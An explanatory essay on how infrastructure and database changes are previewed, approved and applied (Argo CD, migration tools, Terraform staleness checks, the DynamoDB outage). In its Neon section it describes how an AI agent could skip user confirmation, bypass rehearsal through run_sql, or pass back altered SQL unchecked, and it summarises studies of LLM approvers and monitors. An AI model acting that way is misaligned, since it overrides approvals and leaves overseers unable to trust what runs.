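By default, Argo CD works out the differences itself, without a dry run. Argo CD's *Diff Strategies* calls this a three-way diff, because it uses the description in Git, the live object and a record of what someone last applied. The record helps explain why a field is in the live object but not in Git. If the record includes the field, someone has since deleted it from Git, and Argo CD should remove it from the live object. If not, the server or a controller probably added it, and Argo CD should leave it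 alone.

Argo CD can also ask the server, by sending each object as a dry run and comparing the answer with the live object. It uses this method automatically for applications that have the newer "server-side apply" option switched on. Webhooks then take part, so a reviewer can learn that a rule forbids the change before the sync starts. The documentation lists several exceptions, though:

- Argo CD doesn't run the dry run for objects that don't exist yet, to save a call to the server, so a webhook's objection to a new object comes only during the sync.
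- It leaves out changes made by mutating webhooks unless the user asks for them.
- It stores the results, and repeats the dry run only after a refresh, a new version in Git, or a change to the application's settings or the live object. Installing a stricter webhook isn't on that list, so a stored diff can be older than a rule that will block the sync.

### Differences that don't matter, and hidden ones that do

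An application can be OutOfSync immediately after a successful sync, and Argo CD's *Diffing Customization* gives the usual causes. The configuration may contain a misspelled field, which the server drops, so Argo CD always reports it as missing. A controller may rewrite the object after the sync. For example, the controller that adjusts the number of copies to the load reorders its list of metrics. Some templates generate a new random string on each run, so the result never matches what was last applied. Two programs may also write the same number differently, such as `100m` and `0.1` for a tenth of a processor.

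A reviewer who sees the same meaningless lines every day will find it harder to spot a new one. Argo CD therefore lets teams ignore particular fields. Its documentation gives the example of `replicas`, the number of copies, which is expected to differ from Git if a controller sets it according to load.

However, Argo CD by default ignores the field only when it makes the diff. Argo CD's *Sync Options* states that a sync still applies the description from Git as it stands. Suppose Git says three copies, the controller has raised the number to twenty for a busy evening, and the team ignores `replicas`. If an engineer syncs a change to a label, the diff she approves has one line, but the sync also cuts the service from twenty copies to three. The controller should raise the number again, but customers may notice in the meantime. The option `RespectIgnoreDifferences=true` makes the sync leave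 ignored fields alone, but only for objects that already exist.

Other options change how Argo CD carries out a sync. With `Force=true`, it deletes an object and recreates it, which the documentation warns could cause an outage. The difference between the two descriptions is the same either way, so a reviewer has to know that the option is set.

### How Argo CD gates a sync

In Argo CD, someone can look at the diff before starting a manual sync, but automated sync applies what is in Git without waiting for anyone. Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy* gives a default interval of two to three minutes between checks. With automated sync, approval has to happen earlier, when a colleague reviews the edit in Git. That colleague sees the changed text, but sees its effect on the live objects only if the team has set up a step to produce a diff at that point.

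Automated sync deletes objects that have disappeared from Git only if the team turns pruning on. Even then, it doesn't prune an application that has no objects left in Git, in case an error removed them. Teams can also set time windows in which syncs may or may not run, as Argo CD's *Sync Windows* describes.

A team can set `Prune=confirm` on objects that nobody should delete by accident, such as a namespace. Argo CD then holds the sync open until someone presses a "Confirm Pruning" button or adds an approval note to the application. The note contains only a date and time, so unlike a saved Terraform plan, it doesn't record which objects the person agreed to delete.

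## What do database migration previews show?

A database migration preview can list every command the tool will run without showing how long the commands will take, which customers will have to wait, or what data will be lost. Similarly, a Kubernetes diff can be correct and still leave out twelve restarts.

A migration is a scripted change to a database's structure, such as adding a table or removing a column. Developers usually keep migrations as numbered files next to the program's code, because the program has to match its database's structure. A migration tool runs the files in order and records in the database which ones it has run, so the next run starts with the first new file. The tool sends the changes to the database as commands in SQL, the language that most such databases use.

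### Printing the SQL

Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python, has developers write migrations in Python and translates them into SQL. Its `sqlmigrate` command prints the SQL for one migration without running it. Liquibase, a migration tool for many kinds of database, has an `update-sql` command that prints the SQL for every migration not yet applied to a given database. Flyway, a competing tool, offers dry runs in its paid editions. A dry run opens a read-only connection to the database, finds the migrations that are due and writes their SQL to a single file.

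These printouts can be incomplete even as lists of commands. A Django migration may contain ordinary Python code, for example to recalculate every order's total, and `sqlmigrate` prints only a comment that this step can't be written as SQL. Liquibase lets developers attach conditions to a change, such as "only if the table is empty", but `update-sql` doesn't check them by default.

Approving a printout doesn't bind Django, which generates the SQL again when someone runs the migration. Flyway and Liquibase come closer to Terraform's saved plan, since a database administrator can read the output file and then run that same file. But the same statements can have different effects on different days. Take this one:

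```
DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_at < '2020-01-01';
```

As with make's `*.o`, a reviewer can read the full statement and still not know how many orders it will delete.

### Comparing structures

With other tools, the developer describes the database structure she wants, and the tool compares it with the existing structure and works out the SQL, much as Terraform compares a configuration with real servers. Atlas supports many databases, and its `schema apply` command prints the SQL and asks for approval before running it. Skeema does the same comparison for MySQL databases, with `skeema diff` to preview the changes and `skeema push` to make them.

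Prisma, a database toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript, makes the comparison in the development environment. It replays the existing migrations in a temporary "shadow" database, compares the resulting schema with the one the developer has described, and writes the difference to a new SQL file. The team reviews the file, and `prisma migrate deploy` later runs it in production. That command doesn't check whether someone has changed the production database by hand, so the reviewed SQL may not match the database's actual schema.

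Comparing two structures also can't show what the developer meant. Suppose she renames the column `gift_note` to `gift_message`. The comparison shows only that one column is gone and another is new, so Prisma and Skeema both generate SQL that drops the first and adds the second. Running that SQL would delete every gift message in the shop. Prisma puts a warning about the data loss at the top of the file, and she can replace the two statements with a `RENAME COLUMN`. Skeema won't drop a column unless the user explicitly allows unsafe changes. Atlas can prompt her to confirm whether she meant a rename.

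### One line and seventeen minutes

Suppose the online shop uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database. It stores each order's total in cents in a column of type `integer`, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647, or about 21 million dollars. The shop wants room for larger orders, so a developer writes a migration that changes the type to `bigint`:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN total_cents TYPE bigint;
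```

All the tools above would show her this statement or something very close to it, and it is exactly what PostgreSQL will run.

An `integer` takes up four bytes and a `bigint` eight, so PostgreSQL has to write a new copy of the whole table and rebuild its indexes, the lookup structures that make searches fast. Meanwhile it holds its strongest lock, `ACCESS EXCLUSIVE`, which stops anyone else from reading the table or writing to it.

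If the table takes up 100 gigabytes and the machine rewrites it at an assumed 100 megabytes a second, the copy takes about 17 minutes, plus the time to rebuild the indexes. During that time no customer can place an order or look one up. The database may also need up to twice the table's disk space, because the old copy stays until the new one is complete.

A very similar statement is harmless:

```
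ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN gift_message TYPE text;
```

If `gift_message` was a `varchar`, PostgreSQL's type for text with an optional maximum length, the stored bytes don't need to change and PostgreSQL only updates its description of the table. If the column held numbers, PostgreSQL would rewrite the table. The SQL statement includes the new type but not the old one, so a reviewer has to look up the table's current structure to tell which case applies. She would also need to know the table's size, which isn't in the SQL either.

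### The queue behind a waiting lock

Even a change that takes a few milliseconds can stop the shop. `ALTER TABLE` needs its lock before it can start, and it can't get the lock while anyone is reading the table. If an accountant has just started a report that reads `orders` for ten minutes, the migration waits for the report to finish.

Reads don't normally block each other, so customers could still look up their orders during the report. But once the migration is waiting for the table, PostgreSQL makes new queries wait behind it, because they would conflict with the lock it has requested. For the rest of the ten minutes, the shop's website can't read its orders, even though the migration hasn't changed anything yet.

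Queries waiting on one table can also block access to others. PostgreSQL accepts 100 connections by default, and each waiting query occupies one. If the website sends fifty queries a second to `orders`, each on its own connection, they use up all the connections in about two seconds. After that, pages that don't use `orders` fail too.

Nobody could have predicted this from the migration alone, because it depends on what else is running at the time. The same file could run at four in the morning without anyone noticing.

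### Linters, timeouts and slow copies

Operators have written linters that search SQL or migration code for statements known to cause trouble, such as Squawk for PostgreSQL and strong_migrations for Ruby on Rails. Both flag most column type changes. A linter normally has no access to table sizes, so it flags a change to a fifty-row table just as it would a change to a 100-gigabyte one. With strong_migrations, a developer can override the warning by wrapping the step in a `safety_assured` block, which records that she considered the risk but not whether her judgment was correct.

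PostgreSQL's `lock_timeout` setting, which is off by default, limits how long a statement waits for a lock. If a migration sets it to two seconds, PostgreSQL cancels a statement that has waited that long, the queries queued behind it go ahead, and the migration can try again later. The setting won't interrupt the rewrite of `orders` once the rewrite has its lock.

To avoid rewriting a table in place, a team can build the new version beside it while customers keep using the old one. GitHub's gh-ost does this for MySQL. It creates an empty table with the new structure, copies the rows over in small batches, and reads the database's log of changes to carry over anything customers do in the meantime. It then swaps the two tables, which takes a short lock. Percona's pt-online-schema-change works similarly but keeps the copy current with triggers, small programs that the database runs on every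 write.

gh-ost has its own preview. Unless the user adds `--execute`, it checks that the migration looks workable and stops. It can also run the whole change on a replica, a second server that keeps a copy of the data. An operator can even have it do all the copying in production but hold back the swap until she deletes a particular file. She then approves the change when the new table is full and she can look at it, and until that point she can simply abandon it.

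PostgreSQL teams often do the same by hand. They add a `bigint` column, have a trigger fill it for new orders, fill in the old orders batch by batch, and then swap the column names. One line of SQL becomes several migrations over several days, and a reviewer has to judge whether each step is safe while the website keeps running.

Some people now write such rules for AI agents. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI for Database Schema Migrations*, gives a set for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent should flag any `ALTER TABLE` on a table of more than a million rows as needing gh-ost or pt-online-schema-change, and should prefer to add columns and fill them before adding constraints. The threshold makes sense, but both tools are for MySQL and the post is about working with Neon, a PostgreSQL service, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would have no usable tool. The preference for adding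 columns is advice to the model that no program can enforce, although Vaughan describes the rules as preventing destructive operations.

### Rehearsing on a copy of the data

The most direct way to find out how long a migration takes is to run it on a full copy of the database. GitLab, a code-hosting company with a very large PostgreSQL database, has described how it does this.

*Database Testing* (abrandl, 2021) traces the design to migrations that failed in production after passing on developers' machines and in staging, the environment where GitLab tried changes first. In January 2021 the staging database was less than 5% of the size of the production one, and its recent data was distributed differently. A failure could block further releases, and the people repairing it often worked without the migration's author because they were in different time zones.

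GitLab already used Database Lab, a program from Postgres.ai that makes "thin" clones. GitLab keeps a replica that is up to date with production but serves no customers, and Database Lab takes snapshots of the replica's storage. Each clone shares the snapshot's data and stores only its own changes, so GitLab can create a full-size, writable clone within seconds. An automated job creates a clone, fetches the code from the proposed change, runs the migrations, posts the results for reviewers and destroys the clone.

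This design is risky because any developer can write a migration, which can contain arbitrary code that runs on real customer data. GitLab therefore cuts the test machine off from the outside network and shows the job's full output only to database maintainers, while everyone else gets a summary.

GitLab considered running the tests on anonymized data but decided against it. Someone would have to decide whether each column was sensitive and check again whenever the database structure changed, and one mistake could expose customers. Anonymized records can also identify people when combined with other information, for instance when someone matches timestamps with public activity. Anonymizing the data also makes the test unreliable, because it changes the distribution of values and the layout of rows on disk, both of which affect how long a migration takes.

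According to GitLab's *Database migration pipeline*, reviewers now see how long each migration took, whether it succeeded and how much the database grew. They also see every query it ran, with timings and the number of rows changed. GitLab doesn't allow a change to merge until the test job succeeds. A slow migration can still succeed, so someone has to read the timings.

GitLab also runs background migrations, which work through a large table in batches over a long period. A rehearsal can't run one to the end, so the job spends 30 minutes running sample batches from across the table, with the time divided evenly among the background migrations under test. This gives a fair estimate of speed but is likely to miss rare bad data. If one batch in a thousand contains a row that breaks the migration and the job samples fifty batches, the chance of finding a bad one is about 5%.

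A clone has no customer traffic, so queries can't queue up on it. The 2021 design called for reporting dangerous locks held during the migration, but the documented results don't include them. A rehearsal of the `total_cents` change would show a statement that ran for 17 minutes, and the reviewer would have to know that this statement blocks reads. The rehearsal also wouldn't show that a quick `ALTER TABLE` is likely to get stuck behind an accountant's report.

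Other companies can buy much of this ready-made. *Database Lab Engine 2.4 is out* (2021), Postgres.ai's release announcement, describes a new component that runs migrations on thin clones of a database as part of a team's automated tests.

### Why lost data is different

If an engineer gives a server too little memory, she can restore the old line in the configuration and apply again. She may have had an outage, but afterwards the server is as it was, because the configuration contained everything needed to describe it.

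Databases don't work this way, because the description covers only the structure. Suppose a developer removes a column that she believes nobody uses:

```
ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN gift_message;
```

The next day she learns that the warehouse prints the messages on cards. She puts the column back in the configuration, and the tool adds an empty `gift_message` column. Django can reverse such a migration automatically, but the column also comes back empty.

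The shop can recover the messages only from a backup made before the change. Restoring the whole database to yesterday would lose a day's orders, so the team would restore the backup to a separate server and copy only the message column across. Orders placed since the change have no messages to recover.

None of the previews gives much weight to the data lost when a migration drops a column. PostgreSQL hides the column's contents without erasing them right away, so the statement finishes almost at once if it doesn't have to wait for a lock, and a rehearsal reports a quick success with no rows changed.

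| Preview | Changing the type of `total_cents` | Dropping `gift_message` |
|---|---|---|
| Printed SQL | One statement, no duration | One statement, nothing about the contents |
| Comparison of structures | The same statement | The same statement, with a warning or refusal in some tools |
| Rehearsal on a full copy | Success after about 17 minutes | Success almost at once |

The change that takes 17 minutes and blocks the shop loses no data, and a rehearsal catches it easily. The drop does better in the rehearsal, even though it can be impossible to undo. A reviewer who relies on the timings will therefore worry least about the statements that delete data. For those, her best evidence is the SQL itself, which contains the word `DROP`.

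### A temporary branch for an agent

Neon sells PostgreSQL databases that users can branch. A branch is a copy of a database that starts with the same data and then changes separately, much like a thin clone. Neon also runs a server that lets AI agents use its service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering a model actions it can call.

The server has two actions for migrations, which Glama's *mcp-server-neon*, a copy of Neon's own introduction to the software, calls "Start" and "Commit". When the agent calls `prepare_database_migration`, Neon creates a temporary branch and runs the SQL there. The agent is supposed to test the result and ask the user for approval before calling `complete_database_migration`, which makes the change on the original branch and deletes the temporary one. The sequence is close to plan-and-apply, but it runs the change on a temporary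 branch instead of predicting its effects.

The approver sees much less than a plan would show. In a worked example from Neon, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for a `created_at` column. The agent reports that it has added the column on a temporary branch and asks whether to commit the change to the production branch. Its message also lists a migration ID, the temporary branch's name and ID, and the result, "Success". The user replies "yeah do it". The message doesn't include the SQL, the new column's type, or how long the change took.

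Neon left these details out on purpose. RNWY's *Neon*, a page in a directory of AI tools, reproduced the server's instructions to the model in spring 2026. They say the agent's message must not contain data types, default values, constraints or SQL. For example, the agent may write that it added the `is_published` column, but not that the column is boolean. Glama's *definitions.ts*, a copy of the source code from November 2025, has the same ban. Neon presumably wanted short messages that people without a technical background could follow, but the ban removes the only information that would let a reviewer distinguish a harmless type change from a 17-minute one.

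The same server has the opposite instruction for its tool that compares two branches. In RNWY's copy, the instruction is to present all the SQL, along with risks such as table rewrites and locks, before carrying the differences over. A user can ask for that comparison before approving a migration. The agent's own software may also print the details of each call before it runs, which would show the SQL.

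### Whether the completed migration matches the rehearsal

According to the instructions that RNWY reproduced, Neon completes a migration by running its SQL a second time, on the original branch. Glama's copy of the introduction is less exact and says that completing a migration "merges" the changes. Because Neon reruns only the migration's SQL, any other repairs the agent made on the temporary branch while testing aren't carried over, and the migration can fail on the original branch after succeeding on the temporary one.

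The SQL for this second run comes from the model. In the November 2025 code, the agent was told to complete a migration by passing the migration's ID, which suggests that the server kept the SQL. Neon later changed this. According to Glama's *CLAUDE.md*, a copy of Neon's notes for agents that work on its code, the server stores nothing between the two calls, which makes it easier to run on many machines at once. It sends the SQL and branch IDs to the model, which has to pass them back. RNWY's copy instructs the model to return the exact SQL from the first step.

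The published descriptions offer no guarantee beyond that instruction. If the model shortened the SQL, fixed a supposed mistake in it or confused it with another migration, the server would have no stored copy to compare it with. Neon could detect such changes without storing anything by attaching a cryptographic signature to the SQL and checking it when the SQL comes back, but neither document mentions one. Terraform passes its saved plan from the plan step to the apply step as a file, so no model has to retype it. Neon's user approves a migration ID, but that ID no longer determines which SQL will run.

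The approval also depends on the model. RNWY's copy tells the agent to ask for confirmation, but in the described workflow the server doesn't check that the agent asked. When Neon launched the server, it wrote that the tools prompt the agent to test a migration and commit it "as it sees fit".

An agent can also skip the whole procedure by using `run_sql`, which runs any single statement on any branch, by default with the rights of the database's owner. Neon offers a read-only mode, but it switches off the migration actions too. Neon can also make the agent log in as a user with fewer rights, but this limits the SQL inside migrations as well as `run_sql`. Neon's category filter can't separate `run_sql` from the migration actions because they are in the same category. A team that wants an agent to alter tables only after a rehearsal has to block `run_sql` in the agent's own software.

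In its current documentation, Neon recommends the server only for development and testing. It tells users never to connect agents to production databases, and to always review an agent's actions before allowing them. (The "production branch" in the worked example may just be the name of a project's main branch, with no live service behind it.) Neon also advises giving agents only anonymized data. This protects customers, but GitLab rejected anonymized copies partly because they distort timings, so a rehearsal that follows Neon's advice may not show how long the migration would take on the real table.

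## What happens when things change between the review and the apply?

A preview describes a change to the system as it was when the tool looked, but a review can take minutes or days, and the system can change in that time. For example, a Neon migration can pass on its temporary branch and then fail on the original because someone altered the original in the meantime. Terraform, Kubernetes and ordinary migration tools have the same weakness. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as if the check still held.

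### Terraform's staleness check

Terraform saves a new snapshot of its state whenever the state changes. Each snapshot has a lineage, an identifier that Terraform chooses for the first snapshot and copies into all later ones. It also has a serial, a whole number that goes up with each new snapshot.

A reply to kansberry in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error* explains that a saved plan records the lineage and serial of the snapshot it started from. When someone applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest snapshot and compares both fields. If either differs, Terraform refuses to apply the plan.

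Suppose an engineer at the online shop wants to move the web server to a larger machine size, and a colleague is working on the shop's firewall the same morning.

| Time | Event | Serial of the latest state | Serial in her saved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The engineer saves a plan to enlarge the server | 41 | 41 |
| 10:20 | The colleague applies a change to the firewall | 42 | 41 |
| 11:00 | The engineer applies her saved plan, and Terraform stops with "Saved plan is stale" | 42 | 41 |

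She has to make a new plan from serial 42, and someone has to review it. If the colleague had deleted the server instead, her old plan would have tried to enlarge a machine that no longer existed.

The lineage protects against a different mistake, applying a plan to the wrong state. The shop may have a test environment whose state is also at serial 41. If she applied the test environment's plan to production, the serials would match but the lineages wouldn't, and Terraform would report that the saved plan does not match the given state.

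According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, HCP Terraform, the company's hosted service, discards a saved plan as soon as another run changes the state, without waiting for anyone to try to apply it. It may also discard a plan that nobody has confirmed within a few weeks.

### Plans refused when nothing relevant changed

The serial covers everything in the state, so the firewall change blocks the server plan even if the two are unrelated. Some operations raise the serial without touching the infrastructure. In the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user whose plan was a couple of days old asked how to find out what had changed. Someone replied that `terraform import`, which puts an existing object under Terraform's management, and `terraform state rm`, which takes one out, alter only the state. Either command makes every earlier saved plan stale.

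kansberry reported a stranger case. Two automated workflows ran at the same time and shared one configuration. The first applied a plan with no changes, and Terraform then refused the second workflow's plan as stale. kansberry suspected the "last modified" time on the state file, but the reply ruled that out, because Terraform compares only the lineage and the serial. When kansberry repeated a no-change apply on its own, neither field moved. The thread ends without an explanation. One possibility is that the first workflow found a small outside change and updated the record to match, which would count as "no changes" to the infrastructure and still produce a new snapshot.

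Terraform has no command for comparing a stale plan with its replacement. One suggested workaround is to print both plans to text files and compare those. This can make the second review much shorter, since a reviewer who approved the first plan needs to read only the lines that differ. However, Terraform masks sensitive values in its printouts, so the comparison would not show a changed password.

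### Changes the check can't see

The opposite error, accepting an outdated plan, is more dangerous. If someone changes the server by hand on the cloud company's website, Terraform's record and its serial don't change, so a saved plan still passes the check.

Whether a change between the review and the apply matters depends on whether Terraform re-reads the real objects before applying a saved plan. HashiCorp's documentation implies that it does not. The command page for `terraform refresh` describes re-reading the objects as part of creating a plan, and the page for `terraform apply` describes a saved plan as a fixed list of steps to carry out. Applying a saved plan creates no new plan, so Terraform would not re-read the objects at any point.

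*terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) reached the same conclusion in a hands-on test. It saved a plan to change an AWS server's size from `t2.micro` to `t2.medium`, then used AWS's command-line program to make the server a `t2.small`. Terraform applied the saved plan without a warning or error, and the server became a `t2.medium`. A manual change to a setting that the plan doesn't touch stays in place until someone makes a new plan.

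The author was relieved that the server ended up at the planned size. But suppose the colleague had moved it by hand to a `t2.large`, which has twice the memory of a `t2.medium`, because the shop was running out of memory. Applying the approved plan, which showed an increase from `t2.micro` to `t2.medium`, would then have halved the server's memory during the emergency without an error.

A new plan would have caught that, because planning re-reads the server's size. But a new plan can't catch changes to things Terraform doesn't record. Suppose a reviewer approves deleting an old test database on Monday because it is empty, and on Tuesday a colleague loads last year's orders into it. The database's configured size, name and settings are the same, so a plan made on Wednesday would look the same as Monday's.

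The simplest protection against manual changes is to prevent them. For teams that let Terraform apply changes without approval, HashiCorp recommends ensuring that nobody can change the infrastructure outside the Terraform workflow. This is hard to maintain during an outage, when the fastest fix is often to make a change through the cloud provider's website.

### Kubernetes and migration tools

Kubernetes stores its `resourceVersion` marker on the live object, not in a separate record that could fall out of date, so the marker changes even if a colleague edits the object by hand. Each object has its own marker, so an edit to the shop's firewall rules wouldn't block a change to its checkout program.

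The `resourceVersion` can still change for reasons unrelated to the edit under review. While Kubernetes replaces the checkout program's twelve copies, a controller keeps updating the Deployment with the number of copies that are ready, and each update changes the `resourceVersion`. A reviewer could approve an edit and find the version out of date seconds later, although nobody had changed the specification. Programs that use Kubernetes therefore often handle a conflict by fetching the object again and repeating their edit automatically. That is reasonable for a program adding a label, but if a person had approved the edit, it would be applied to a version she hadn't reviewed.

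Migration tools mostly check the migrations they have already run. Flyway stores a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, for each one. Before running new migrations, it recalculates the checksums of the old files and by default stops if one has changed. Liquibase does much the same. This catches edits to a migration that has already run in production, but not a column that an administrator added by hand. It also doesn't show whether the new migration is the one that someone reviewed, because the tool has no checksum for a file it has not yet run.

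### Locks and queues

Teams have added rules to prevent problems between review and apply. The most basic is a state lock. If the team's state storage supports locking, Terraform locks the state while a command runs, so two people can't apply changes to the same infrastructure at once. But Terraform releases the lock when the plan is finished, so the state isn't locked during the hours when a colleague reads the plan.

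HCP Terraform queues runs during those hours. Each workspace, which holds one configuration and its state, handles one run at a time. HashiCorp's *Remote operations* explains that the service doesn't plan the next run until the current one has finished, because the current run might change what the next one would do. Each run also keeps the configuration and variables it started with, so new commits during the review affect only later runs.

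The queue saves a lot of reviewing. Suppose ten engineers each save a plan at serial 41. The first apply makes the other nine stale. If everyone still waiting plans again after each apply, the team will have made 55 plans by the time all ten changes are in, compared with ten if it uses the queue.

However, a run that is waiting for confirmation hasn't finished, so a slow reviewer holds up everyone queued behind her. HCP Terraform makes two exceptions. Plans that can never be applied skip the queue, and so does the planning step of a saved plan. An engineer can therefore create a saved plan without waiting, but she may lose it if another run finishes first.

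Someone can also lock a workspace by hand, for example during maintenance. New runs then wait until somebody unlocks it, according to HashiCorp's *Manage and view runs*.

### Applying before or after the merge

Teams that keep their configuration in version control also have to choose whether to apply an edit while the pull request is still open or after merging it into the main branch.

HCP Terraform's standard arrangement is the one in the AWS workshop, with the final plan and the apply both coming after the merge. The service also makes a plan when an engineer opens the pull request, but reviewers can only read that one, and nobody can apply it. Because the final plan is made after the merge, it takes into account everything that other people applied during the review. The drawback is that reviewers may spend an hour discussing the first plan, while whoever confirms the second, which is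 the one that gets applied, only glances at it. If automatic apply is switched on, nobody reads the second plan before it is applied.

Atlantis, an open-source program that runs Terraform in response to comments on pull requests, normally applies changes before the merge. It saves the plan it posts, and commenting `atlantis apply` applies that saved plan. If the apply fails halfway, the engineer can fix the configuration in the same pull request. But until the merge, the main branch doesn't describe the real infrastructure, and a colleague who starts from it would get a plan that undoes the new change. Atlantis uses its own locks to keep two pull requests from working on the same configuration.

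Atlantis' *Command Requirements* lists three conditions that a team can demand before an apply:

- `approved` requires approval from someone other than the author. On GitHub, anyone who can read the code can give it.
- `mergeable` requires that nothing blocks the merge, which can include the team's own rules about tests and reviewers.
- `undiverged` blocks the apply if the main branch has changed since the latest plan.

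None of these requirements is on by default. The approval also belongs to the pull request, so it still counts if someone runs a new plan afterward. And `undiverged` compares the configuration files, not the infrastructure, so it wouldn't detect that somebody had resized a server by hand.

GitLab's *Atlantis Setup Guide for Infrastructure Deployments* combines these rules by requiring both approval and mergeability, but has Atlantis take the lock only at the apply. Two engineers can then review plans for the same configuration at the same time. If both plans come from the same state serial, Terraform should reject the second after the first apply changes the state.

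### How an old plan took down DynamoDB

On the night of October 19, 2025, DynamoDB, one of AWS's database services, became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region for almost three hours. The outage also caused failures in other AWS services that lasted until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to an automated system that works by plan and apply, with no person reviewing the plans.

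The system manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the directory that translates names such as `dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` into numeric addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers (machines that spread traffic over many servers) and the share of traffic each should get. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the system keeps working if one fails. Each Enactor updates a list of names one at a time.

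Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. The outage then took five steps:

1. One Enactor passed this check and began its updates, but unusual delays held it up on several names.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every name.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
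4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name and replaced the newer plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which by now was in use, and the main name lost all its addresses.

AWS confirms that the first Enactor's check was stale by the time the Enactor acted on it. Operators had to repair the record by hand because the deletion left the system in a state that no Enactor could update.

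Gergely complained in the newsletter article *What caused the large AWS outage?* that the summary didn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team later explained the delay in a talk, which Kazuya published as a machine-made transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor must lock a name before updating it, and it waits and retries if another Enactor holds the lock. One Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind.

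Howard also said that the system could tolerate an old plan for a while, because an Enactor would soon install a newer one. So the stale check alone would probably have done little harm. But the clean-up relied on the assumption that a plan this old was no longer in use, and the delay had made that false too.

The locks worked as intended, but each covered a single name, while the freshness check ran once for the whole list. The other Enactors could therefore move ahead between one name and the next. Terraform also checks the serial only once, at the start of an apply, but with state locking on, no other Terraform run can change the state until the apply ends. The lock doesn't stop someone from changing the infrastructure through the cloud's website during a long apply.

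AWS switched the system off worldwide and promised to fix the race condition and add protections against applying wrong plans. According to the transcript, the fix was running in every region by October 28.

### Approvals that expire within seconds

The DynamoDB plans went out of date within minutes, and an AI agent's approval can go out of date even faster. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happens in control systems where a program monitors equipment and proposes adjustments, and a language model approves or rejects each one before it takes effect. The equipment's state keeps changing while the model evaluates the proposal.

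One study used five simulators: a network of wireless sensors, a tuner for cloud computing, an online marketplace that repairs itself, an image-recognition service that switches between models, and a system that assigns jobs to workers. In each, it checked a proposed action against a fixed rule, first in the situation at the time and then, with the action unchanged, in the situation some steps later. In the sensor network, the rule was that no more than 10% of data packets may be lost.

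After eight steps, the verdict had changed in 5.3% of cases in the job system and 48.4% in the sensor network. These figures include actions that the rule first rejected but would later have allowed. Among actions that the rule had approved, between 3.4% and 24.7% were no longer acceptable eight steps later. The length of a step differs between simulators, so the rates can't be compared as if they covered the same amount of time.

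Acting faster wouldn't have helped everywhere. In the sensor network and the cloud tuner, the verdict had already changed in close to 48% of cases after one step, and waiting longer made little difference. In the marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, so faster approval would have helped there.

The paper's remedy gives each approval its own lifetime:

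```
lifetime in steps = distance from the limit / average recent change per step
```

If packet loss is at 6%, four percentage points below the limit, and has recently moved by 0.4 points a step, the approval lasts ten steps. If loss has been moving by one point a step, the approval lasts four, so the method replaces an action that takes effect after eight steps with a safe default. The method also caps the lifetime and keeps it finite when nothing has moved recently. With this rule, the share of expired approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8%.

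Any such fall could come partly from blocking more actions, including good ones. Shraga and colleagues checked this only in the sensor network, where the simulator scores each run. The score was −960 both with no time limit and with the calculated lifetimes. It worsened to −1200 with a fixed deadline, which rejects every approval past a certain age.

No person approved anything in these experiments. The approvals in the main comparison came from the fixed rule, and the paper didn't test the time limit on a language model's approvals. In a separate replay of approvals by four small or inexpensive models in the sensor network, 11.5% to 36.8% were invalid eight steps later, but some of those had been wrong from the start. The method also needs a number with a known limit, such as packet loss, and there is no comparable number for whether an agent may still delete a database that was empty on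 Monday.

### Agents that check first and act later

An agent can create the same gap without an approver. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay a bill only if the account has enough money. The agent reads the balance, works out the next step and then makes the payment. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) collected 66 tasks of this general kind, involving banking, travel, messages and office files. They went through the steps by hand and found that 56 of the tasks could go wrong if something changed between the check and the action.

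They tried three defences. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor, which used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of actions in advance, caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own. The third defence combined the check and the action into one operation, so the model no longer ran between them, and this cut the gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

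With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five in a set of 66. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans that the authors found vulnerable by hand, so it presumably counts only what the weak monitor noticed. The benchmark counts opportunities for things to go wrong and doesn't measure how often they do.

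The shorter gap is the more solid result, but it only applies if nobody has to approve the action. A half-minute review of the agent's request creates a gap many times longer than the one the researchers removed.

### What strict freshness costs

The strictest rule is to cancel an approval whenever anything changes, as Terraform does for changes in its state. Someone then has to review the plan again, and something else may change during that review. If changes arrive at random and each review takes the same time, the average number of reviews needed is *e* to the power *r*, where *r* is the average number of changes during one review and *e* is about 2.718.

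A team that changes its infrastructure twice a day and reviews a plan in fifteen minutes has an *r* close to zero and rarely has to review a plan twice. If several agents work on the same system and together make a change every ten seconds, while a person needs thirty seconds to read a request, *r* is 3. The reviewer would have to review each request about twenty times before one approval stayed valid long enough to use, and she would probably start approving without reading well before that.

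The average number of reviews falls quickly if only the changes that matter are counted. If one change in thirty affects the object in the request, *r* drops to 0.1 and she needs 1.1 reviews on average. Kubernetes gets some of this benefit by giving each object its own version, and Terraform teams get some by splitting a large configuration into several smaller ones, each with its own state.

Another option is to make the condition part of what she approves. Instead of approving "delete the test database", she approves "delete the test database if it is empty", and the program checks the condition and deletes the database in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Lilienthal and Hong's combined operations could work this way, with the approval coming before both the check and the action. The approval then lasts as long as the condition is true, and she doesn't have to look again. But someone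 has to think of the condition in advance, and Monday's reviewer, who knew that the database was empty, might not have thought to write it down.

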